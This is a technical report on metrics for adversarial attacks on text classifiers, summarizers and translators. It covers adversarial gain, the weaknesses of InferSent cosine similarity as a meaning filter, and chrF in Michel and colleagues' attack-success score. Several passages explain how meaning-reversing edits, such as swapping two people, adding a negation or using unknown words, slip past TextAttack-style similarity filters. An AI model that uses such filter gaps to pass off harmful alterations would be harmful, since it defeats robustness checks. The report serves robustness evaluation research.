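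The negative limits may come from how Henderson and colleagues calculated the intervals. Their paper does not name the method, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), an earlier paper by Henderson and others, used the "pivotal method". In this method, the lower limit is twice the estimate minus a high percentile of the bootstrap averages, as the code of the Python package pydistinct shows. If a few extreme values push that percentile above twice the estimate, the lower limit becomes negative.

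If they used the pivotal method here as well, one can work backwards to the percentiles themselves:

| Output distance | Published interval | Interval from percentiles | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | −1.93 to 25.32 | 2.18 to 29.43 | 0.85 |
| Label change | −3.96 to 42.5 | 2.7 to 49.16 | 1.18 |

On this reading, both intervals lie above the baseline, so the attacks had a higher gain than real pairs, although how much higher is very uncertain.

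These percentiles also suggest that a few reviews may account for most of the averages. If 3 of about 1,500 altered reviews had an input distance of zero and a changed label, each would have a gain of 10,000, and together they would add about 20 to the average. If the remaining reviews averaged 2.7, the overall average would be 22.6, as published. A bootstrap sample would miss all three reviews about 5% of the time and include seven or more copies of them in total about 3% of the time. That would put the limits at about 2.7 and 49, which match the percentiles. The same three reviews can also account for the Jensen–Shannon row.

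This reconstruction is only one possibility, since other sets of values could produce the same figures. If it is right, removing three reviews would lower the average gain from 19 times the baseline to a little over twice the baseline.

### Comparing attacks with unrelated texts

The baseline compares unrelated texts, while an attack's gain compares two versions of the same text. This difference alone can make the attack's gain look high. The effect is clearest in the row that counts changed words and changed labels. Two random reviews differ in nearly all their words, and their labels differ about half the time. If they differ by 28 words, their average gain is about 0.5 / 28, or 0.018, which equals the published baseline.

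An attack that changes the label by changing one word has a gain of 1, about 55 times that baseline. The gain is the same whether the attack fooled the classifier by changing "film" to "films", or changed "good" to "bad" and the classifier correctly changed its label. InferSent distances could separate these cases only if the encoder places "good" and "bad" far apart. With the invented distance of 0.20, the correct label change would have a gain of 5, more than four times the baseline of 1.18.

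A fairer baseline would use pairs of real texts that are as close as the attack pairs. Some would be paraphrases, and others would differ by a word that changes the correct answer. The gains of a sound model on these pairs would show how much a model's output should change after a small edit.

The baseline of 2.174 is also an average, and its narrow interval reflects how precisely Henderson and colleagues estimated that average, not how much individual gains vary. Some ordinary pairs must have gains above 2.174, or the average would be lower, so a gain above it is not unusual in itself. Identifying unusual gains would require knowing, for example, the level that only 5% of real pairs exceed.

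Henderson and colleagues also did not collect human ratings, so their results do not establish that high-gain outputs are wrong more often than low-gain ones. Their statement that the attack changes meaning on average is based on the InferSent distances themselves.

A low gain does not prove that a model is sound either. A classifier that labels every review positive has a gain of zero, however much an attack changes the input. Adversarial gain can therefore help identify oversensitive models but not overstable ones, such as the reading models that did not distinguish between two quarterbacks.

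### Replies and possible repairs

Henderson and colleagues concede that their distances "are not perfect", but consider them adequate for assessing performance. They note that measuring similarity of meaning requires understanding language, and that it is hard to build encoders that work well across many kinds of text. They therefore suggest learning an embedding space for each task, in which distances between inputs correspond to distances between correct outputs.

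Such a space might capture the change from "hamas-led" to "gaza-israel", which would remove the most extreme gains. For sentiment, it might also place "good" and "bad" far apart, so that a correct change of label no longer had a high gain. But it would not solve the Bundesliga problem, because the new summary would still be compared with the old one. Henderson and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside the gain where the correct answers are known, which would address this problem.

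They also suggest measuring adversarial gain in people. Human readers could summarize or classify the original and altered texts, and the change in their answers would show how much a competent reader reacts to each edit. This would supply the missing baseline of close pairs, since people and the model would respond to the same alterations. But it would take far more work than random pairing, and they did not try it.

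### Later ratios of the same kind

Later researchers have used similar ratios, usually starting from the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) applies such a ratio to explanations that score each word's influence on a classifier's label. The attack tries to change these scores without changing the label, and the measure divides the change in the scores by the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences.

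One of their examples shows why dividing by the input distance can be useful: it makes a faithful rewording count for much more than a nonsensical one. Changing "press" to "hit" in the text "press the delete key" gave an input distance of 0.02, and the correlation between the old and new scores fell to −0.05. They convert a correlation r into a distance of (1 − r) / 2, so the ratio is about 0.525 / 0.02, or 26. An older attack changed "press" to "newspaper", which gave a correlation of 0.6, an input distance of 0.2 and a ratio of only 1. The published ratios, calculated from unrounded distances, are 30 and 1.1.

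But this ratio also depends on the encoder. In another example from Ivankay and colleagues, the attack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers" in a text about the quarterback Ben Roethlisberger. The Steelers were his own team, so the headline now set him against his teammates. The similarity score was still 0.97, and the ratio was 14.9. They also measured whether an attack made the text less predictable or less grammatical.

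*SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses two of the weaknesses of adversarial gain. (This is a different Cheng from the lead author of Seq2Sick.) It compares each text with its neighbours in the data instead of with random texts, and it penalizes low ratios of output distance to input distance as well as high ones. If γ is this ratio for a pair, the score for a text is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. A ratio of 1 contributes 2, while ratios of 2 and ½ both contribute 8.125. A model that gives nearly the same output for different inputs therefore no longer looks robust. However, the distances come from the model's own first and last layers, so the score does not show whether two texts mean the same to a reader.

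Another way to avoid near-zero denominators is to count edits, since two different texts are always at least one edit apart. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes doing this with the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. LipsLev, a 2024 training method, uses this distance to limit how much a classifier's output can change with each edit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model's local sensitivity as the largest shift in its output distribution after a single edit. These measures are well defined, but they ignore meaning. Turning "now" into "not" takes only one edit, but a model's output should sometimes change a lot in response.

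*Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) uses a ratio for the opposite purpose, to judge whether two texts are similar. The ratio is the distance between their initial word embeddings divided by the distance between their representations after a language model has processed them. Random word substitutions should change the later representations more and so lower the ratio. The paper proposes this measure because it finds that cosine similarity between contextual embeddings generally fails to separate similar texts from dissimilar ones.

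Morris and colleagues also wanted a single definition for all attacks on text, but they kept the comparison of inputs separate from the comparison of outputs, as TextAttack does with its constraints and goal functions. An altered input that fails the input test therefore doesn't count as a success, however much the output changes, and there is no ratio to become very large when the input distance is near zero. TextAttack uses InferSent only to compare inputs, so the number of successes depends on which changes of meaning InferSent detects.

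## What InferSent does and does not register

Adversarial gain and TextAttack's InferSent filter both use the cosine between two InferSent embeddings to measure how far a text's meaning has changed. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) developed the encoder with a different aim. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, they sought embeddings that researchers could reuse for many tasks, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment or matching captions to images. They trained the encoder on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other.

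### From words to a sentence embedding

InferSent starts with a pretrained vector of 300 numbers for each word, which stays fixed during training. One recurrent network processes the sentence word by word from left to right, and a second does so from right to left, each carrying forward information from the words it has already processed. Each network produces 2,048 numbers per word, so every word ends up with 4,096 numbers that also depend on the words around it.

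Max pooling then reduces these lists to one by keeping the largest value that any word has in each of the 4,096 positions. If the three words of a sentence have 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in the first position, the embedding begins with 0.9. On average, a word supplies about 585 of the values in a seven-word sentence and about 100 in a forty-word sentence, so changing one word will usually have less effect in the longer sentence. However, Conneau and colleagues found that after training, the words carrying most of the meaning supplied more of the values.

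InferSent's design did best of the seven its developers compared, both on the training task and on other tasks. Facebook released two versions, one built on GloVe word vectors and a later one on fastText vectors. *Semantic similarity estimation for domain specific data using BERT and other techniques* (2025) still includes the second version in its comparison.

### What the training rewarded

The training data came from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of an image and wrote one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. InferSent encodes the two sentences of a pair separately as u and v, and a classifier then receives four lists joined together:

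(u, v, |u − v|, u ∗ v)

At each position, the third list holds the absolute difference between u and v, and the fourth holds their product. The classifier uses these 16,384 numbers to predict "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Training adjusts both the encoder and the classifier to make the correct label more likely.

None of these labels means that two sentences have the same meaning. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) includes an SNLI pair labelled entailment, "A small girl wearing a pink jacket is riding on a carousel" and "The carousel is moving", in which the second sentence omits the girl. Contradiction does not always mean a reversal, either. SNLI also gives that label to "Several people are trying to climb a ladder in a tree" and "People are watching a ball game", which describe different scenes.

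The training also never used cosine similarity. The cosine adds up the products u ∗ v with equal weight, while the classifier can give each position whatever weight helps it choose a label. If two embeddings each contain 4,096 numbers of equal magnitude and differ only in the sign of 41 of them, their cosine is (4,055 − 41) / 4,096, or 0.98. A classifier that puts most of its weight on those 41 positions could still label the pair a contradiction with near certainty. The embeddings can therefore encode a contradiction that barely lowers the cosine.

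Even so, the training may have made the cosine more useful as a side effect. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the difference and the product introduced "a notion of distance". Reimers and Gurevych (2019) later provided some evidence for this in *Sentence-BERT*, using their own encoder trained on the same kind of data. They measured how well its cosines ranked sentence pairs compared with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The score was 66.04 when the classifier received only u and v, 80.78 when it also received the difference, and 80.44 when it received the product as well. So the difference seems to draw similar sentences together, at least in their encoder, though nothing in the training sets how close a paraphrase must be.

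### Agreement with human ratings

Semantic similarity benchmarks contain sentence pairs that people have rated from 0 to 5, and an encoder is scored on how closely its cosine similarities correlate with those ratings. On the 2014 benchmark, InferSent's correlation was 0.68. It rose to 0.70 when Conneau and colleagues added MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 labelled pairs from ten kinds of writing and speech, to the training data. The same network without training reached 0.39. Averaging a sentence's word vectors gave 0.54 with GloVe and 0.65 with word2vec, so InferSent's lead over the best simple average was small.

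Reimers and Gurevych found similar results across seven benchmarks. InferSent's average rank correlation was 65.01, compared with 61.32 for averaged GloVe vectors and 71.22 for the Universal Sentence Encoder. On two of the seven benchmarks, InferSent did worse than the averaged vectors.

Conneau and Kiela report much higher scores for InferSent, 88.3 on SICK-R (sentence pairs rated for relatedness) and 75.6 on the STS Benchmark, but they trained a further model on the embeddings to predict the ratings. With the plain cosine, Reimers and Gurevych obtained 65.65 and 68.03 respectively. The two papers use different kinds of correlation, so the gaps are only approximate, but they suggest that InferSent's embeddings contain information about similarity that the cosine does not capture. Adversarial gain and TextAttack both use the plain cosine.

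InferSent did worst on a collection of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. People had rated two arguments as similar only if both made the same claim for the same reason. Tf-idf, a form of word overlap that gives rare words more weight, was a better guide to meaning here than either embedding method. It scored 42.95, compared with 34.00 for averaged GloVe vectors and 26.63 for InferSent.

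### Word order and roles

An average of word vectors doesn't depend on word order. Suppose "the" has the vector (1, 0), "dog" (2, 3), "bit" (0, 4) and "man" (3, 1). The vectors for "the dog bit the man" add up to (7, 8), and dividing by five gives an average of (1.4, 1.6). "The man bit the dog" has the same five words, so it has the same average, and the cosine between the two sentences is exactly 1. The faithful paraphrase "the man was bitten by the dog" contains "was", "bitten" and "by", so its cosine with the original will almost always be below 1, which ranks it below the reversal.

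InferSent can in principle distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order, because its two networks process the words in sequence. In *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018) compared 445 sentences, such as "Matilda encouraged Sophia to compete in a match", with a passive version and a version that swapped the two people. InferSent's average cosine similarity to the original was 0.98 for the swapped version and 0.94 for the passive. The passive was closer in only 2.24% of cases, or about ten sentences. It was never closer with averaged GloVe vectors, and it was closer in 4.71% of cases with SkipThought, the best of the five encoders.

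The passives were not always exact paraphrases. Zhu and colleagues give the passive of "Harley asked Abigail to bake some muffins" as "Abigail is asked to bake some muffins", which no longer mentions Harley. A lower InferSent score for such a sentence is partly justified. But that does not explain why swapping the two names, which reverses who asked whom, lowered the score by only 0.02.

InferSent is slightly more sensitive to scrambled sentences. Zhu and colleagues also cut sentences at a chosen word and swapped the two parts, which turned "A dog is running on concrete and is holding a blue ball" into "concrete and is holding a blue ball a dog is running on". InferSent placed a true paraphrase closer to the original than the scrambled version in 72.92% of 623 cases, but the average similarity to the original was close, at 0.96 for paraphrases and 0.94 for scrambled sentences. SkipThought,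 a recurrent encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences, gave the scrambled versions an average of 0.40 and ranked 99.84% of the cases correctly.

An attacker who swaps two people in an input would therefore easily pass an InferSent filter. Similarly, if an attack makes a summarizer reverse who attacked whom, the new summary may lie only about 0.02 from the old one, and this serious error will count as a very small change under a measure such as adversarial gain.

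### Shortcuts from the training data

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, tested InferSent on comparisons, where the words alone do not determine the answer. They trained their own copy on SNLI and checked its classifier's labels rather than cosine similarities. The table shows how they paired "The woman is more cheerful than the man" with other sentences. Each type had 14,670 pairs.

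| Type | Follows from it | Contradicts it | Accuracy, averaged vectors | Accuracy, InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | the same sentence again | the man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.00% | 50.37% |
| "More" and "less" | the man is less cheerful than the woman | the woman is less cheerful than the man | 30.24% | 50.35% |
| "Not" | the man is not more cheerful than the woman | the woman is not more cheerful than the man | 48.98% | 45.24% |

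The two sentences in each row contain the same words, or can be rearranged to do so. A model that ignores word order must give both the same label, so it can get at most half of them right. InferSent scored just above 50% on two types and below 50% on the third. In a follow-up, *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) point out that a model can reach 50% without using word order, so InferSent's 20-point lead over averaged vectors on the second type does not prove that it uses order.

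InferSent's classifier labelled nearly all sentence pairs with the same words as entailment, including those that reverse the comparison. It labelled nearly all pairs with "more" in one sentence and "less" in the other as contradictions, including "the woman is more cheerful than the man" and its exact paraphrase, "the man is less cheerful than the woman". As a test of meaning preservation, it would wrongly accept the reversal and reject the paraphrase.

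Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the cause in SNLI and found that simple rules about words predict many of its labels:

| Pairs in SNLI | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 33.3% |
| The 1,000 pairs with the most shared words | 8.5% |
| Pairs with a word and its antonym | 61.2% |
| Pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" | 58.4% |

A classifier can therefore do well on SNLI by treating high word overlap as a sign of no contradiction, and an antonym or a negation as a sign of contradiction. The evidence is weaker for antonyms than for overlap or negation. Among the 10,000 pairs with the most shared words, which most resemble the comparisons, 24.8% were contradictions. Within this group, the share was only slightly higher for pairs with an antonym, at 28.9%, but was 60.0% for pairs with a negation.

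To test whether the network's design was the problem, Dasgupta and colleagues added 40,000 comparison pairs to the training data, an increase of about 7%. A copy trained from scratch on the combined data classified at least 99.55% of new comparisons correctly, and its SNLI accuracy was 84.96%, compared with 84.84% before. When they instead trained the original model further on comparisons alone, it did equally well on comparisons, but its SNLI accuracy fell to 56.37%.

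So a network of this design can use word order when the training data require it. But the new comparisons followed the same patterns as those added to the training data, so the result does not show that the retrained encoder would also distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Dasgupta and colleagues also did not measure whether its cosine similarities had improved.

Henderson and colleagues knew of this work when they chose InferSent for adversarial gain. They cite it to support their point that general-purpose encoders are hard to build. They also list it in their review of attacks, as a case where reordering words or replacing "more" with "less" changes a classifier's label.

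### Negation

InferSent improves most on averaged vectors in handling negation. Zhu and colleagues took 674 sentences and made two versions of each, one with a synonym for the verb and one with "not" added or removed. A good encoder should place the synonym version closer to the original. The table gives the average cosines and how often each encoder did this. P-Means joins several kinds of averages of word vectors, and Sent2Vec averages vectors for words and short phrases.

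| Encoder | Cosine with synonym version | Cosine with negated version | Synonym version closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.974 | 0.988 | 13.06% |
| P-Means | 0.985 | 0.995 | 6.82% |
| Sent2Vec | 0.913 | 0.935 | 41.99% |
| SkipThought | 0.883 | 0.820 | 78.19% |
| InferSent | 0.947 | 0.886 | 91.10% |

InferSent also did best at matching different forms of negation. In 85.78% of sentence sets, it placed two negated sentences, such as "there is no girl cutting butter" and "a girl is not cutting butter", closer to each other than either was to the positive sentence. SkipThought did so in 22.96% of sets, and the others in less than 2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the many negations in inference data. The link between negation and contradiction in SNLI probably helps too, since a classifier that relies on "not" trains the encoder to represent it clearly.

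That advantage shrank when the faithful version was shorter than the original. Zhu and colleagues compared sentences such as "'We made our own decision,' he said" with the quoted clause alone and with a negated version of the whole sentence. InferSent gave the clause an average cosine of 0.89 and the negated version 0.95, and scored the clause as closer to the original in only 18.45% of 567 cases. Dropping "he said" removes some information, but InferSent usually scored it as a larger change than negation, which reverses the claim about the decision.

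The average for negated sentences was 0.89 in one test and 0.95 in the other, about the same as the average for synonyms. How far a negation moves an InferSent embedding depends heavily on the sentence.

### Words without a vector

InferSent can only encode words that have a word vector. TextAttack's copy of the code deletes all other words before encoding a sentence. If an attack misspells "terrible" as "terrxble", the filter compares "the film is terrible" with "the film is". If an attack replaces one unknown word with another, the two texts are identical after the deletion and their similarity is 1, whatever the words mean. Two texts containing only unknown words also get a similarity of 1, because only sentence markers are left to encode.

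This may explain the near-zero input distances in the gain paper, though that is an inference. In the example where "gaza-israel" replaced "hamas-led", the output distance was below 0.47 if Henderson and colleagues cut it off after two decimals. With their gain of 4,693.82 and a constant of 0.0001, the input distance was then less than

0.47 / 4,693.82 − 0.0001 ≈ 0.00000013

If either word had had a vector, it would have passed through both networks and affected the values of the words around it. The embedding would then very probably have changed more. The simplest explanation is that the code deleted both words and encoded the same sentence twice. The same could have happened with "fiorentino brio", the addition that produced the infinite gain. Henderson and colleagues do not report which vocabulary they loaded, and a fault in their scripts could have had the same effect.

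How often this happens depends heavily on the vocabulary. TextAttack uses the second version of InferSent and loads only about the first 100,000 word vectors from a fastText file that, judging by its name, holds two million. Rare surnames, technical terms and unusual misspellings are most likely to be missing. If neither surname in a sports report has a vector, the filter cannot detect an attack that swaps the winner and the loser.

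### InferSent as a filter in TextAttack

TextAttack's documentation still lists InferSent among the encoders that researchers can use to reject altered texts. By default, the filter requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the altered text and the original. This threshold comes from a general class that other encoders also use, so it was not chosen specifically for InferSent.

Judging by the averages that Zhu and colleagues found, 0.8 is very lenient:

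| Change to the sentence | Average InferSent cosine | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verb replaced with a synonym | 0.95 | kept |
| Active changed to passive | 0.94 | mostly kept |
| "Not" added or removed | 0.89 | reversed |
| "Not" added or removed, sentences with a reported clause | 0.95 | reversed |
| Two parts of the sentence exchanged | 0.94 | usually lost |
| Two people exchanged | 0.98 | reversed |

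All six averages are above the threshold. Raising it to 0.92 would separate the average synonym from the average negation in the first test, but the other three harmful changes would still pass. No threshold could accept the average passive and reject the average swap of two people. The exact values may differ for the version that TextAttack loads, and individual sentences will score above or below these averages.

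Two settings change how strict the filter is. One limits the comparison to a window of a set number of words, which should make a single change count for more in a long text. The other compares each altered text with the previous altered version instead of the original. The meaning can then drift, since two successive changes that each score 0.8 could leave the final text with a cosine of only 0.28 to the original. By default, TextAttack encodes the full text and compares it with the original.

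InferSent is not the usual choice, however. Of the seven published attacks that Morris and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper on TextAttack, three filter candidates with the Universal Sentence Encoder and none uses InferSent.

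## Character overlap tested against human ratings in machine translation

The strongest evidence for measuring meaning by overlap comes from machine translation. Michel and colleagues had people rate how well altered sentences kept their original meaning. chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, correlated with these ratings better than BLEU did. They also proposed a formula that compares how much an attack damages the input with how much it damages the translation.

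### Weighing the input against the output

An attack on a translator should keep the meaning of the source sentence and destroy it in the translation. For the source, Michel and colleagues score the similarity s between the original x and the altered sentence x′ on a scale from 0 to 1. For the translation, they score the old output o and the new output o′ against a human reference r and calculate the relative decrease:

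d = (s(r, o) − s(r, o′)) / s(r, o)

If the new output scores at least as well as the old one, d is 0. Otherwise, d is the drop in score divided by the old score, so a drop from 0.60 to 0.45 gives a d of 0.25. This division makes results comparable across languages, since the score of a system that translates French well can fall further than the score of one that translates Czech badly.

The success score adds the two parts:

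S = s(x, x′) + d

S is above 1 when the translation loses a larger share of its score than the source does. If the source similarity is 0.80 and the translation's score falls by 25%, S is 1.05.

An attack that leaves the sentence unchanged scores 1 + 0, and one that replaces it with unrelated text and ruins the translation scores roughly 0 + 1. Both land on the dividing line of 1, and neither is evidence about the translator. S compares the input and output changes by subtraction and can never exceed 2, whereas adversarial gain divides them and so becomes very large when the input distance is near zero.

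The sum gives equal weight to a point of source similarity and a point of translation quality, though they may not be equivalent. Setting d to 0 for improved translations also raises averages. If an alteration made half of all translations 10% better and the other half 10% worse, the average decrease would be 5%, even though overall quality had not changed. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using S only where a single number is needed.

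### Three ways to alter a sentence

The formula works with any measure of similarity, so Michel and colleagues needed to find out which one best matched human judgment. They produced altered sentences with an attack that uses the translator's gradients to pick the word replacements most likely to cause an error. They ran it in three versions, shown here on the French for "Why do this?":

| Version | Allowed replacements | "Pourquoi faire cela ?" becomes |
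|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | any word in the vocabulary | "construisant faire cela ?" (building) |
| Nearest neighbours | the ten words with the closest embeddings | "interrogez faire cela ?" (interrogate) |
| Letter swaps | the same word with neighbouring inner letters swapped | "Puorquoi faire cela ?" |

Each letter swap must produce a word outside the translation model's vocabulary. If no swap does, or the word is too short, the attack repeats the word's last letter. Michel and colleagues considered such swaps likely to preserve meaning, citing a 1981 psychology experiment in which swapped letters gave readers little trouble.

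### The human ratings

French speakers rated 900 pairs of original and altered sentences, 300 from each version of the attack, with equal numbers of one, two and three replacements. English speakers rated 1,200 pairs, each consisting of a reference translation and a machine translation. In 900 of these the machine had translated an altered sentence, and in 300 an original one. Two people rated each pair, and if they disagreed a third made the final decision. They used this scale:

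| Rating | How the two sentences compare |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely different meanings, or one sentence is meaningless |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning |
| 2 | Some key information differs |
| 3 | Same key information, different details |
| 4 | Essentially the same meaning, but some wording is unnatural |
| 5 | Essentially the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed |

The scale mostly measures meaning, but the step from 4 to 5 depends only on fluency. A readable misspelling should therefore get a 4, although the raters had no specific instructions about typing errors.

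Michel and colleagues then calculated how closely BLEU, METEOR and chrF correlated with the ratings. METEOR also matches words, but it accepts different forms of a word and, in languages with the necessary resources, synonyms and paraphrases.

| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All French pairs (inputs) | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| All English pairs (outputs) | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
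| French, unconstrained | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French, nearest neighbours | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French, letter swaps | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

chrF came first in every row. Its lead over METEOR was statistically significant for the French pairs as a whole but not for the English ones, where METEOR can draw on a list of synonyms. chrF needs no such list, which makes it easy to use in languages that lack one.

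chrF's sensitivity to how many words the attack replaced explains at most part of its success here. Its correlation was still 0.486 among pairs with one replacement, 0.588 among those with two and 0.560 among those with three.

### What a correlation of 0.586 leaves open

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. For chrF and the French ratings, this is 0.586², or 34%. Predicting each French rating from chrF would give a typical error only 19% smaller than guessing the average rating every time. chrF accounts for 25% of the variation for the English pairs and only 15% for the letter swaps.

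Some of the unexplained variation must come from the raters, since people disagree and no measure can predict their disagreement. Michel and colleagues do not report how often the first two raters differed, so it is hard to say how much better a measure could have done. The figure for letter swaps may also be low because readers gave nearly all the misspelled sentences a 4, which would leave little variation for any measure to predict.

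A researcher also can't set a similarity threshold from a correlation alone. The closest guidance is that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a threshold of 78 would reject one faithful alteration in ten. The number of unfaithful alterations it would accept isn't reported, and without it researchers can't tell whether the reported successes are real.

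The sample probably favoured overlap measures too. Replacing "why" with "building" reduces both the overlap and how much of the meaning is preserved, and three such replacements reduce both further. Overlap therefore tracks meaning well when most alterations are of this kind. It stays high when a small edit reverses the meaning, as in "the film is good" and "the film is bad", but the attack did not search for antonyms or negations, so such pairs were probably rare.

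The study shows that chrF is the best of three overlap measures for these alterations. It did not test a sentence encoder, so it is unknown whether InferSent or the Universal Sentence Encoder would have done better or worse. Michel and colleagues say that other measures would fit their framework but that they limited themselves to three. Two years later, in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Michel (2021) still considered it unclear how to efficiently measure the similarity in meaning of two sentences.

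### Scoring the attacks

Michel and colleagues used chrF for both halves of their test. The table gives their averages for a word-level French–English LSTM after three replacements per sentence. The values of S are calculated from the two columns before it, and the last row shows what an unaltered sentence would score.

| Attack | Source chrF | Relative decrease in the translation's chrF | S |
|---|---|---|---|
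| Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.62 | 15.22 | 0.93 |
| Letter swaps | 86.62 | 23.60 | 1.10 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

Of the three attacks, the unconstrained one damages the translation most, but it damages the source just as much, so it scores the same as leaving the text unchanged. Letter swaps harm the translation nearly as much but do only about half as much damage to the source.

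Michel and colleagues repeated this for three source languages, two architectures (LSTM and transformer), and models that take whole words or pieces of words as input. Letter swaps scored between 1.03 and 1.10 in all twelve combinations. The nearest-neighbour attack never reached 1, and in ten of the twelve it scored lower than the unconstrained attack, because limiting the choice of words reduced the damage to the translation more than the damage to the source.

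Letter swaps succeed partly because a word-based model treats every misspelling as the same unknown word, which it can at best copy into the translation. The LSTM that takes pieces of words as input had a smaller decrease, 19.75 instead of 23.60.

It may also reflect the choice of measure. Swapping two letters leaves most of a word's characters in order, so the word still scores well on chrF, but METEOR treats it as an unknown word. When Michel and colleagues scored the source sentences with METEOR instead, the nearest-neighbour attack scored as more faithful than letter swaps for Czech and German, though not for French. They defend chrF on the ground that it agreed better with human ratings, even on nearest-neighbour replacements. But that evidence comes from French, the one language where the choice of measure did not change which attack scored higher. They also do not report the average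 human rating for each attack, which would have shown directly which one people judged more faithful in French.

### A misspelling that chrF gets wrong

Michel and colleagues give two examples of letter-swap attacks, one that succeeded and one that failed. The successful one misspelled three words in a sentence about reinvesting money in lawsuits, and the translation changed from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus". The source chrF was 80.89 and the relative decrease was 84.06, which give an S of 1.65.

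The failed attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969." (It was in July 1969) to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969." Anyone who reads French will understand the altered sentence, but its chrF is only 54.46. The reason is visible in the counts. Without spaces, each version has 21 characters, and the two swaps break many of the longer runs:

| Length of run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
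| Runs that match | 21 of 21 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 19 | 8 of 18 | 5 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Share | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Precision and recall are equal because the sentences are the same length, so chrF is the average of the six shares, 0.5446. "The film is bad" scores 0.63 against "the film is good", higher than the readable misspelling, even though it reverses the review. A threshold of 78 out of 100 would reject both, but in a longer sentence either change would break a smaller share of the runs and could pass. The sentence about lawsuits scored 80.89 with three misspelled words.

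The output side of this example goes wrong as well. The relative decrease is 0, which should mean that the translation got no worse:

| Text | English | chrF against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | This is from July, 1969. | |
| Old translation | This was in July 1969. | 0.343 |
| New translation | This is. in 1969. | 0.350 |

The new translation omits the month and is ungrammatical. But it begins with "This is", like the reference, and the matching character runs gained there slightly outweigh those lost with "July". The two scores were calculated for this report from the published sentences. S is therefore 0.54, and Michel and colleagues list the attack as unsuccessful. A person would probably count it as a success, because a readable misspelling made the translator drop a fact.

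One short sentence is weak evidence of how often this happens. Averaging over thousands of sentences can reduce the effect of such errors, but it doesn't help a researcher who uses chrF to accept or reject individual examples.

### Training on altered sentences

Michel and colleagues used the word-based LSTM to test whether preserving meaning also matters when training a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust. During training, they made three replacements in each source sentence and kept the original reference as the correct translation. They trained some models only on the altered sentences and others on both the altered and original versions, weighted equally.

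The table gives the French–English results. Higher is better for ordinary test sentences, and lower is better for the damage done by letter swaps.

| Training | chrF on ordinary sentences | Relative decrease under letter swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.60 |
| Unconstrained alterations only | 53.39 | 25.67 |
| Letter swaps only | 55.60 | 15.72 |
| Original and unconstrained | 55.55 | 24.92 |
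| Original and letter swaps | 55.88 | 16.08 |

Training only on unconstrained alterations lowered the model's score on ordinary sentences by 2.28 points, compared with 0.07 for letter swaps. In Czech and German the losses were 2.83 and 3.15 points, compared with 0.47 and 0.45 for letter swaps. Michel and colleagues attribute the larger losses to training pairs in which the altered sentence no longer matched its translation. For example, a model trained to produce "Why do this?" from a French sentence with "building" in place of "why" learns an incorrect translation. Adding the original sentences back to the training data removed most of the loss.

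The robustness column is weaker evidence because Michel and colleagues measured robustness only against letter swaps, a kind of alteration that only one of the models had trained on. The losses on ordinary sentences don't have this problem, and they support the claim that alterations should keep the meaning. They are less useful for judging whether chrF is the right way to check this, since the letter-swap rule, rather than a chrF threshold, kept these alterations faithful.

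### Overlap measures in recent translation contests

Since 2019, developers have trained measures on human ratings of translations, and language models can now grade translations when prompted. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest comparing how well these and older measures predict human ratings. The contest is relevant to the output side of the test because it concerns translation quality, but it does not pair original inputs with altered ones.

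*REBEAL* (2026), a study of translation measures, describes chrF as superseded by trained measures in the 2024 contest but still in wide use. In the 2025 contest, however, chrF and two word-embedding measures, YiSi-1 and BERTScore, took the top three ranks for judging individual passages, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

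*Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan Team's report on its translation models, includes official results for 2026. The table compares 2025 and 2026. COMET22 is a measure trained on human ratings. The language model is GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026.

| Measure | Passages, 2025 | Systems, 2025 | Passages, 2026 | Systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.601 | 0.890 |
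| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMET22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| Language model | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.736 | 0.924 |

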